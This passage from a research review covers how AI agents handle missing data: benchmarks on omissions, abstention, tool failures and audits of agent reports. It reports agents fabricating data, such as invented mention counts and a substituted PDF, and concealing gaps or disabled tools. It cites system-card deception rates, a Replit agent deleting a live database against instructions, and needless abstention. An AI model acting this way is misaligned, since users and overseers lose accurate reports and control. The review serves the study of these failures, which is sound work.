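Fu and colleagues suggest, as an initial hypothesis, that the reason lies in attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on relevant parts of the text as it processes each token. A removed line leaves no tokens in the copy for the model to attend to unless a marker is added.

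The marker result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the marker also shows the model where to look. The model then only has to find the same place in the original and copy out the missing line, which would be easier for a person too.

The hypothesis also can't mean that attention makes omissions impossible to find, because the missing lines are still in the original and a model can look for each line's match in the copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 95% on number sequences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found that attention can represent the absence of a particular word. In one example, a feature inside the model activated on a certain word unless "twitter" also appeared in the text. Absences may be harder for models to detect when nothing specifies what to look for.

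An agent that reads a table column can notice a null, but an event that was never recorded leaves no marker. An agent reading telemetry has only the equivalent of the shortened copy, with no original to compare it with.

### Facts left out of clinical notes

Some doctors use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Companies often check these notes with a second language model, called a judge, which compares each note with a transcript of the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges notice when a note leaves something out. The transcript shows what was said, but the judge has to work out which facts belong in the note.

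The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error. The copy left out a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. They tried eight judge designs, which differed in what the prompt asked for, how the judge answered and how many times it ran.

A useful judge should score the flawed note below the accurate one. The eight designs did this in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties count as half, and guessing would score 50%. Two of the designs showed the same pattern with a Gemini model as the judge.

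In practice, a judge sees only one note and must decide whether to flag it. The design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Another caught 42% of the omissions but flagged 32% of the complete notes.

More reasoning helped the judges somewhat, raising one judge's score for omissions from 57% to 67% on a subset of the pairs. The judges also got better at spotting additions, so the difference in scores between the two kinds of error remained.

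Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones worked better. A model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The judge then checked whether the note contained each fact, and the system flagged the note if a critical one was absent. This caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same procedure caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

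On the same subset, adding the list to the judge's prompt raised the score on pairs only from 57% to 63%, while requiring a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 79%. Averaging the verdicts into one score per note made omissions hard to detect. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average.

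Most omissions still went undetected. When the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, the single prompt caught only 4 of 57 cases. The omissions were artificial, and the thresholds that worked on these notes didn't work on notes from commercial products.

The method nevertheless suggests that an agent is more likely to find a gap in telemetry if asked whether each version of an app has any records than if asked whether the data look complete. The agent still needs the server's list of versions, just as the judge needed a transcript.

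### Empty and stale tool responses

Agents often get their data from tools, such as a program that searches a database, and a tool can return nothing without reporting an error. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded agents using tools that worked, then ran the same tasks again with one tool response changed. They tested 12 kinds of fault in ten scenarios each. Three of them are relevant here:

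| Agent | Timeout | Empty response | Outdated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple tool use | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Each number is how many of ten scenarios an agent passed. To pass the empty-response test, an agent had to treat the response as a lack of data, not as evidence that there was nothing to find. An agent makes the same mistake as one that fails this test if it reports that no errors occurred during an hour when the OpenTelemetry Collector was down.

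Four of the five agents handled every timeout correctly, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro usually handled empty responses correctly. A timeout produces an explicit failure, whereas an empty list looks like a normal result.

All of the agents had trouble with outdated data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Llama and both Gemini agents presented this figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added an estimate of 1.43 billion, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure. An agent that reads last night's copy of an accounts table could make a similar error if it doesn't check the date.

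Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. Retrying failed calls raised its timeout score from 3 to 10. Combining all the fixes raised its score for empty responses from 1 to 7, but no fix improved its score for outdated data.

These scores are imprecise because each fault had only ten scenarios. An agent that passes five could have a true success rate between about 24% and 76%. Llama passed eight of the ten server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only five when the researchers reran them to test the fixes. The researchers also wrote the scenarios for empty and outdated data themselves, and they advise treating the findings as a hypothesis.

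Most of these models were also well behind the best available in July 2026, when the paper appeared. But newer ones still have trouble with missing inputs. In *TrustDABench* (2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues found that eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, seldom declined to answer when necessary data had been deleted.

### Events that left no row

The table experiments show that models can get a metric wrong even when the gap is visible, either because they overlook the empty cell or because they find it and handle it wrongly. Code helps with the calculation, but functions that skip nulls can hide the gap.

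None of these experiments tests what an agent does when some events have no row and the remaining table looks normal. In RADAR, for example, Gu and colleagues made clean tables of a set size by taking only some of the rows from larger source tables. The correct answer covers only the rows in the smaller table, so a model is right to treat that table as complete. A company's event table can look just as clean, but a manager wants a metric for all the events, including those with no row.

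None of AgentCheck's 12 faults returns only half of the matching rows, which would leave the agent with plausible data and no error message. Its empty responses come closest, but an empty response is a clue that data may be missing.

A direct test could use the support-agent example. Researchers would give an agent a table of 1,200 outcome records with no nulls and access to a server log of 10,000 sessions. They would ask for the success rate without mentioning the log, and see whether the agent reports the table's 85% as the rate for all sessions or first compares the two counts. They could then vary the share of sessions with recorded outcomes and make failures more likely than successes to go unrecorded.

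Current models might be better or worse at noticing missing rows than empty cells. Nothing in the table would suggest a problem, but an agent that routinely checks its row counts against another source could find the gap with a single query.

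## Controlled experiments: whether models answer when the records cannot settle the question

An agent that finds a gap still has to decide whether to answer. In the support-agent example, a check against the server log would show that 8,800 of the 10,000 sessions have no outcome record, but not how many of those 8,800 succeeded. Researchers use the term abstention for declining to answer because the evidence doesn't settle the question. They test it with questions that nobody could answer from the information supplied.

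### Questions with key facts removed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. In a typical question, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

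The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, and almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on ordinary problems but generally made them abstain even less.

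The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that was absent from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but still failed to abstain. A manager who receives only the finished metric would not see that doubt.

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing information. An agent that reported 85% with a clear warning about the 8,800 sessions would count as abstaining. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The model that graded the responses was right about 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

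### Finding the cause of a failure from partial telemetry

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to telemetry analysis. Each model read the telemetry from an automated agent workflow and had to decide whether the run had failed and, if so, which step caused the failure.

Suppose the workflow has to update order A. Early in the run, the researchers make one component pass on a reference to order B instead. Order B also exists, so nothing fails yet. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference and finds order B. The workflow updates order B without an error, and a final check reports the mismatch. The benchmark contains 216 runs with faults like this, spread evenly over nine components, and 96 runs without faults.

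With the full telemetry, all five models detected nearly every failure. They identified the exact step that caused it 34% to 97% of the time.

Zhu and Pu then removed parts of the telemetry. One reduced view kept the type and status of each step, the tool calls and the links between steps, but left out the tools' results. Two others kept only general fields that fit OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, a related standard for AI applications. In all three, the F1 score for detecting failures stayed between 99.5% and 100%, but the models found the correct step at most 0.5% of the time. In about 98% of the faulty runs, they blamed the update to the wrong record, which the fault had caused.

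The missing information was mostly about decisions. When the researchers hid only which reference each component had chosen, accuracy fell to zero for every model. When they hid the tools' inputs and outputs instead, four of the five models were at least as accurate as with the full telemetry. The extra detail about later steps may have led the models away from the cause.

The models did worse on real failures. On 218 recorded failures from three public agent systems, they found the decisive step 10% to 24% of the time with full telemetry, and never when the researchers hid the contents of each step.

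### Runs that look identical but have different causes

A wrong answer in these tests could mean that the model misread the evidence or that the evidence was insufficient. To separate the two, Zhu and Pu paired each faulty run with another in which the wrong reference came from a different component. Everything else was the same, so when the choice of reference was hidden, the model received exactly the same text for both runs. Any single cause the model names is then unsupported, even if it is correct for one of them. The 1,200 outcome records in the support-agent example likewise don't determine the success rate, since they fit any rate from 10.2% to 98.2%.

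The prompt explicitly instructed the model to answer "insufficient evidence" when the records could not settle the question. Zhu and Pu used 72 pairs and made two ambiguous versions of each. The sparse version hid as much as possible, while the detailed version kept as much as possible without revealing a difference within the pair. They also included versions that identified the cause, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always abstaining.

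No model named a cause in a valid answer to any sparse case. The detailed cases produced very different results. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported answer, and how often it abstained needlessly when a detailed run did identify the cause. The "rule out" columns come from a prompt that asked the model to eliminate other possible causes before answering:

| Model | Unsupported, standard prompt | Unsupported, rule out | Needless abstention, standard prompt | Needless abstention, rule out |
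|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model's skill at finding causes did not reliably predict whether it would abstain when the records were insufficient. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the correct step in 97.2% of runs with full telemetry, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave over three times as many unsupported answers.

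### Why detail might invite an answer

A detailed run shows a wrong record, an update and a failed check, so a model can always name a suspicious step, while little stands out in a sparse run. Models may treat a plausible sequence of events as an explanation even when the fact that would identify the cause is missing.

The sparse runs also had more visible markers of missing data, because the word "REDACTED" replaced each hidden field. Models may have responded to those markers, much as the "missing line" marker helped them find omissions in AbsenceBench. The markers probably aren't the whole explanation, because models also abstained when fields were missing without being marked. One view in the earlier test left fields out this way and kept little more than the order, type and status of the steps, and models abstained in nearly half of their responses to faulty runs in that view.

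If detail prompts models to answer questions the records cannot settle, ordinary telemetry is a difficult case, because it is very detailed and has no marker for unrecorded events.

How the question is asked also seems to matter. In the test that hid only the choice of reference, the answer format allowed "insufficient evidence", but 98.1% of all responses named the step that looked up the wrong record. Since that figure covers five models, Claude Opus 5 must have named a cause in at least 90% of its runs. In the abstention test, which asked only about the cause and stated when to abstain, it named one in 12.5% of the detailed cases. An agent that abstains reliably with one prompt may therefore rarely abstain with another.

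### The cost of needless abstention

Asking models to rule out alternatives reduced unsupported answers for three of the five models, but all three also abstained more often when the evidence was sufficient. When asked to do this, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer about a third of the detailed cases it could have solved.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the evidence is insufficient. Let q be the share of such cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the prompt prevents unsupported answers in 30.6% of them and causes needless abstentions in another 9.7% of the rest. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the prompt helps when:

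30.6q > 9.7(1 − q)

This is true for GPT-5.6 Sol when q is above about 24%, and for GPT-5.5 when q is above about 8%. If an unsupported answer does ten times as much harm as a needless abstention, the threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol falls to about 3%.

With the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a cause in every detailed ambiguous case, and the share of all cases they handled correctly fell by about 12 percentage points. On a fresh set of runs, the prompt reduced DeepSeek's unsupported answers but not Qwen's, so a company would have to test it on its own model and data.

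An agent computing a metric can often avoid this trade-off. It can report a success rate for the recorded sessions only, or a range for all sessions. Both are useful and supported by the records. Zhu and Pu's scoring allowed no such partial answer, because a model had to name one cause or abstain. The benchmark also concerns the cause of one failure at a time, whereas a success rate summarises thousands of events. GPT-5.5's 87.5% therefore doesn't mean it would report an unsupported success rate 87.5% of the time.

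The runs were also artificial, and nearly all involved a wrong reference that took effect later. A pilot with only 25 faulty runs tested a second kind of fault and gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of causes with full telemetry and none when the faulty decision was hidden.

### Missing logs and unfinished investigations

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents decide what to look at, whereas researchers chose what the model could see in the tests described so far. The benchmark contains logs, settings and alerts saved from 754 faults that the researchers created in two demonstration applications running on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. Agents based on eleven models searched the saved data to find the faulty component and the type of fault.

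Wang and colleagues examined wrong diagnoses and found that agents sometimes didn't treat a failed component's lack of logs as evidence. A program that never started can't write logs, so their absence may help identify the fault. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate kinds of error and don't estimate how common this one is.

This is compatible with AgentCheck, where an agent passed only if it treated an empty response as a lack of data. An agent can reconcile the two if it knows whether a working component would have produced logs. If one would have, missing logs mean that either the component or the logging failed, and neither justifies reporting zero errors. In Cloud-OpsBench, a query outside the saved data can also return an empty result, so an agent may need a second source to find out why a result is empty.

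Agents also reached correct diagnoses without collecting enough evidence for them. GPT-5 did this in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. In one investigation, an agent saw that a service's response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and concluded that someone had put an artificial delay in the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent never opened it to check.

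Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 such cases from three models. In 73, the agent stopped at an error message without tracing its source. In 22, the agent guessed while the evidence was still inconclusive. In the remaining five, the agent found valid evidence that the scoring system didn't recognise. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would give all 100 full marks and mark an abstention as wrong, which would make guessing the better strategy.

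The software around the model strongly affected how much evidence the agent collected. On the larger application, GLM-5.1 gathered all the required evidence in 38% of cases when it ran in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and in 81% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Codex, its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%, and it used about 60% more tokens.

It is often unclear whether real telemetry could have settled a question. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, examined 70 failures from a public benchmark. Their agent, based on GPT-5.2, fully solved only 12, yet the component at fault had unusual readings in 69, so many of the errors could have come from misreading available evidence. But 69 is an upper limit on the solvable cases, because other components may also have had unusual readings, and a reviewer who already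 knows the answer can find support for it more easily than an agent can. Zhu and Pu's identical pairs remove this doubt, but they come from artificial runs.

### Missing images and broken tools

AI companies run simpler tests of the same behaviour and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They remove something the model needs, such as an image or a working search tool, and check whether it answers anyway.

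OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3:

| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a chart, with the image removed | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tasks with a broken tool | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |

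"Deceptive" here means that the response misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with disabled tools and missing content, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement was much larger on tests that resembled this training than on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions. Training a model to report missing images may therefore be less effective at getting it to report that a month of telemetry is missing.

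Later models didn't improve steadily. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of questions about missing images when the prompt set strict output rules, such as allowing only an integer, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to a conflict between following the format and abstaining. With more lenient rules, GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the questions, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1, so the format can't explain the whole increase. These figures may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because the two system cards describe the scoring differently.

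The effect of strict formats matters for metrics because companies often send an agent's output straight to a dashboard or another program. If the field accepts only a number, the agent has nowhere to report that most of the events are missing. Adding a second field for the share of events recorded, or allowing a null, would let the agent follow the format without hiding the missing data.

These tests use deliberately difficult cases. In a large sample of real use, OpenAI's monitors classified 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

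Anthropic's models show a similar improvement over a longer period. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided making things up in 84.8% of prompts that required an unavailable tool, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, Mythos Preview scored 93.8%. Earlier models had often invented both the tool call and its result, as if a database had run the query. A metric based on an invented result has a recorded share of zero, although it may look like one computed from real records.

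OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models received tasks that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages omitted this fact ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have finished or checked something, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products, so the gap between the models may be smaller in those products.

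All these tests remove an input completely, so, like AgentCheck, they don't show whether a model would question a metric computed from a small share of the events.

Models can also ask too many questions. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added a check for unnecessary requests for confirmation, a problem it had found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking the user when the answer could change the outcome. To apply that rule to a metric, an agent must first work out how much the missing events could change the result.

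## Audits and incidents: gaps hidden in analyses that ran normally

A manager who asks an agent for a metric usually sees only the finished report, and a report that doesn't disclose missing data looks like any other. Researchers have compared agents' reports with logs of the agents' actions to find out how these gaps get hidden.

### Three ways to hide a gap

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the success rate in the support example, and it answers 85% without mentioning the 8,800 sessions that have no outcome record. The agent may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and left it out of the report. It may also have made up outcomes for the missing sessions. Each explanation needs different evidence:

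| Behaviour | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Not noticing the gap | A log in which the agent never compares the 1,200 records with another count, and reasoning that never mentions a gap |
| Noticing the gap and not reporting it | A log or reasoning in which the gap appears before the agent writes its report, and a report that omits it |
| Filling the gap with invented data | Figures that no query returned and that don't follow from the data the agent received |

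An agent that overlooks the gap can write the same report as one that conceals it, so readers can't tell which happened from the report alone. Logs help but may not settle the question, because a model might notice a gap without writing anything about it, and a log that contains both counts doesn't prove that the model noticed the difference.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly strict standard for concealment. The agent must have seen an important fact before writing the report, and the report must either imply that it is complete or be one in which the agent should have disclosed the fact. The output of code the agent runs counts as known to the agent only from its next turn.

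Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much logs and code help a language model detect methodological flaws in research by two automated "AI scientist" systems. The model was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Both systems sometimes analysed only part of the data they received, or generated their own, without saying so in the paper.

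### Silent errors in a data-analysis agent

A silent error is a wrong result returned with no sign that anything failed. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and 405 of those runs (69.8%) were silent errors.

They assigned each silent error to one of five categories:

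- wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong files or rows
- wrong transformation, such as a faulty join
- wrong calculation
- wrong output
- fabricated or unsupported data

Errors of scope or selection were the most common, affecting 17.6% of the results DS-STAR delivered, or about 170 tasks. Transformation errors affected another 12.4%, or about 120 tasks.

In one example, an agent combined two tables with an inner join and lost a whole year of data, just as account D's upload disappeared from the photo app's average. The join ran without an error. In another, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

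These categories describe what went wrong in the analysis, but only the fabrication category shows whether the agent had noticed the problem. Many of the errors had nothing to do with missing data. Yan and colleagues don't say who classified the errors.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of agents failing to notice a problem in the data. The researchers altered the identifiers that link contracts to recipients in a data set on US government spending, for instance by swapping the digit 0 and the letter O, so an ordinary join would lose rows. When given a hint about the altered identifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 50 tool calls per attempt trying to match the records. Without the hint, they made about 39 and 23 respectively, never discovered the alterations, and returned wrong answers.

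### A runtime that checks each step

Yan and colleagues also built a runtime, a program that carries out an agent's operations and checks them. They named it RADAR, like the unrelated benchmark of tables with planted faults. It works as follows:

1. Before the analysis starts, the runtime scans the files. It records what each one contains and whether it read the whole file or only part of it. It also groups related files, such as one file per year, so that the agent can consider them together.
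2. The agent submits each operation in a fixed format that names the input tables and the settings.
3. The runtime compares some kinds of operation with what it has recorded about those tables. If it finds a conflict, it rejects the operation and explains why.
4. If the operation goes ahead, the runtime records details of the result, such as its columns and number of rows. It questions suspicious results, such as a join that returns no rows, but the agent decides whether to change anything.

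The runtime treats a complete list of values differently from a partial preview. Suppose the agent filters a table for the country "United States". If the runtime has a complete list of the column's values, and it contains only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects the filter and shows the agent those values. If the runtime has only a preview, it lets the filter run, because "United States" might appear further down. It accepts a list as complete only if the list's length equals a separate count of the column's distinct values.

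In the ranking example, the runtime rejected the merge because the agent hadn't specified how to pair the rows. In the missing-year example, the agent inspected the data and the runtime kept the output, which revealed the missing year and helped the agent repair the join.

The table shows the number of silent errors across all 1,054 tasks, including tests with parts of the runtime removed:

| System | Silent errors |
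|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
| Full runtime | 289 |
| Runtime without the initial look at file contents | 409 |
| Runtime without checks, feedback and repairs | 377 |

The full runtime made fewer silent errors than DS-STAR even though it answered more often. It failed to deliver a result on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. The initial look at the files seems to have mattered most, since removing it brought silent errors back to DS-STAR's level.

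The runtime cut transformation errors from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Scope and selection errors made up more than half of the remaining silent errors. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that the runtime can compare an operation with the tables it has, but often has no record of which data the question requires.

Missing events are hard to catch for the same reason. In the support example, the runtime could read all 1,200 outcome records, find nothing inconsistent and accept the 85% figure, even though the table doesn't include outcomes for all 10,000 sessions.

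### Partial results that look complete

In most of the experiments on missing inputs described earlier, the agent could notice an empty cell, an empty response or a broken tool. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested a case closer to missing telemetry in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made the tools fail in nine ways, one of which was to return incomplete but plausible data with no error message.

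In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a file, and the agent reported the total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000. The correct total was $48,750. When this fault was active, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, compared with 15.3% when the tool refused access to the data. The rate was probably higher among runs where data was actually missing, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool returned a type of output that the fault couldn't alter.

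The $32,000 figure was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received, though Kaynar and colleagues call these answers fabrications. An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up values reduced wrong answers from 15% to 6% when the tool refused access. It didn't help when the data were incomplete (38% without the instruction, 40% with it), probably because the agents hadn't noticed that rows were missing.

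Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised the rate for incomplete data to 52%, so reasoning seems to help agents catch some gaps. Adding a stronger model to monitor the agent lowered the rate only to 32%. The monitor started work after an error appeared, and no error appeared in most of these runs.

A truncated tool response is much less dangerous when the agent needs only one value, because a missing value is easy to spot, whereas an agent can still compute a total from half the rows of a table. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up single facts, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable answer. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. With their standard prompt, 3.5% of replies were dishonest when the tool's response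 broke off before the value, none when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned "REDACTED" in place of the value.

### Invented and substituted data

Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEE*, report that an agent hid gaps in several ways. Before building their own text-analysis system, they ran ten sessions with Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,000 news articles.

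In one session, the agent wrote a demonstration script that analysed only 50 articles, 2.5% of the total, then presented the output as the full analysis and declared the task complete. In another, it joined all the articles into one text and cut that off at a million characters, which left only 500 to 700 articles, and it gave no warning.

In three of the six sessions that required a multi-step analysis, the agent reported findings without running the code it had written. One report included invented counts of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris.

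The log alone wouldn't prove that the agent knowingly presented the 50-article demonstration as the full analysis. Lee and colleagues link this case to the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The conversation had grown too long, so the agent may have lost track of what the script covered. These ten sessions, with a model from early 2025, show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

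Agents can also replace missing data with general knowledge. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on commercial data services, and 94 of 192 runs ended with a search that returned no rows. In 12% of those 94 runs, the agent invented a figure. One answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number that came from the model, not the service. In 41%, the agent wrongly reported that there was nothing to find. Most of the responses included some kind of caution.

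### Known problems left out of the report

When a tool returns an error message, it is harder to argue that the agent didn't notice. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked 11 models from 2025 or earlier questions about a file and disabled the tools for reading it. Kimi K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did best, failing to report it in 27.5%. In other tasks, some agents that couldn't download a file wrote a fake version and used that.

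*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on problems they have found. It gave 13 models quality-control tasks in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, engineers need to know that a gauge is reliable before they analyse its measurements. In 174 cases, the agent correctly recorded that a check had failed and then ran the analysis that depended on it. An agent would make a similar mistake if it found that only 12% of sessions had data for a metric and then reported the metric as 85% for all sessions.

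A bad step in the log doesn't always lead to a misleading report. Experts read the reports from 32 runs in which the agent had wrongly continued after a failed check. Seventeen reports used the invalid result or recommended an action based on it. The other 15 left it out or used an acceptable alternative. Peng and colleagues estimate that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of cases where a check had failed (interval 31% to 61%). The experts didn't measure concealment directly, since a report can mention a failed check and still rely on the invalid result.

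Zhang and colleagues' *AgentDecept* measures concealment in everyday tasks such as sorting email and returning purchases. The researchers added pressures, such as a notice that conflicted with the user's request or a file that turned out to be empty. A language model then compared each agent's report with its log and classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, compared with 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

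In 343 of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge classified across all nine models, the agent made a false claim, and in 69 it left out something it knew. In one task, the user wanted to send a PDF that turned out to be empty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote replacement text, attached the new file and didn't mention the substitution. The judge may have missed other omissions, as language models did when they checked clinical notes.

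*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' reasoning with their answers on a much larger scale. Young gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and studied the 10,506 answers that followed the hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In another 0.5% of cases, the words appeared only in the answer.

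This gap may partly reflect the method, a search for keywords such as "source" and "pattern". Reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain one. Quiz answers also differ from data reports, where readers would expect a warning about missing records. None of these studies compares what agents say about missing events in their reasoning with what they disclose in their reports.

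### Why incidents and audits don't give a failure rate

Agents have also caused harm outside tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and security demonstrations involving AI agents. According to one record, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to make changes. To establish whether an agent also concealed such an action, an investigator would need its messages to the user as well as its logs.

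Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry, because the number of agent runs that caused no incident is unknown. The registry's contents also depend on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. But these reports exist only because someone noticed the damage. People often notice a missing file but may never notice a plausible but wrong average, so collections of incidents probably underrepresent silent errors in metrics.

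Audits like the one in Fail Loudly avoid this problem because they check every task in a known set, but the silent-error rate still depends on the denominator. DS-STAR's 405 silent errors were 70% of its zero-scored runs, 42% of the results it delivered and 38% of all its tasks. Researchers chose those tasks to be difficult, and the audit excluded partly correct answers, which can also contain silent errors.

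A company that wants to know how often its agent's reports have hidden gaps could have analysts recheck a random sample of past reports, including ones nobody had questioned. The analysts would need the original logs, plus a second data source to find events that were never in the agent's tables.

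## How an agent can check the recorded share and report it

An agent can check for missing events before it reports a metric. Suppose the manager in the support example asks again for last month's success rate. The agent has to decide which sessions count, find out how many there were, work out what share have an outcome record and ask why the rest don't. It can then report a plain figure, a corrected figure, a range or no overall figure. Survey organisations and medical researchers already have rules for most of these steps.

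### Deciding which events are in scope

The server logged 10,000 sessions, but some may not have been requests for support. An engineer may have been testing the app, or a customer may have opened the chat window and typed nothing. The agent has to decide how to treat such sessions before it counts anything. It also has to choose which dates to cover, which time zone to use and how long to wait for late records.

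Survey researchers face the same question when nobody answers the door, because the house may be empty. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), the response-rate rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, sort every sampled case into one of four types: interviews, eligible cases with no interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. If only complete interviews count as responses, the response rate is:

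I / (I + P + N + e × U)

I is the number of complete interviews, P the number of partial ones, N the number of eligible cases with no interview, and U the number of cases of unknown eligibility. The researcher has to estimate e, the proportion of the U cases that are eligible.

Suppose 2,000 of the 8,800 sessions without an outcome record might have been empty chats. The recorded share then depends on e:

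| Share of the 2,000 doubtful sessions in scope (e) | Sessions in scope | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 12% |
| Half | 9,000 | 13.3% |
| None | 8,000 | 15% |

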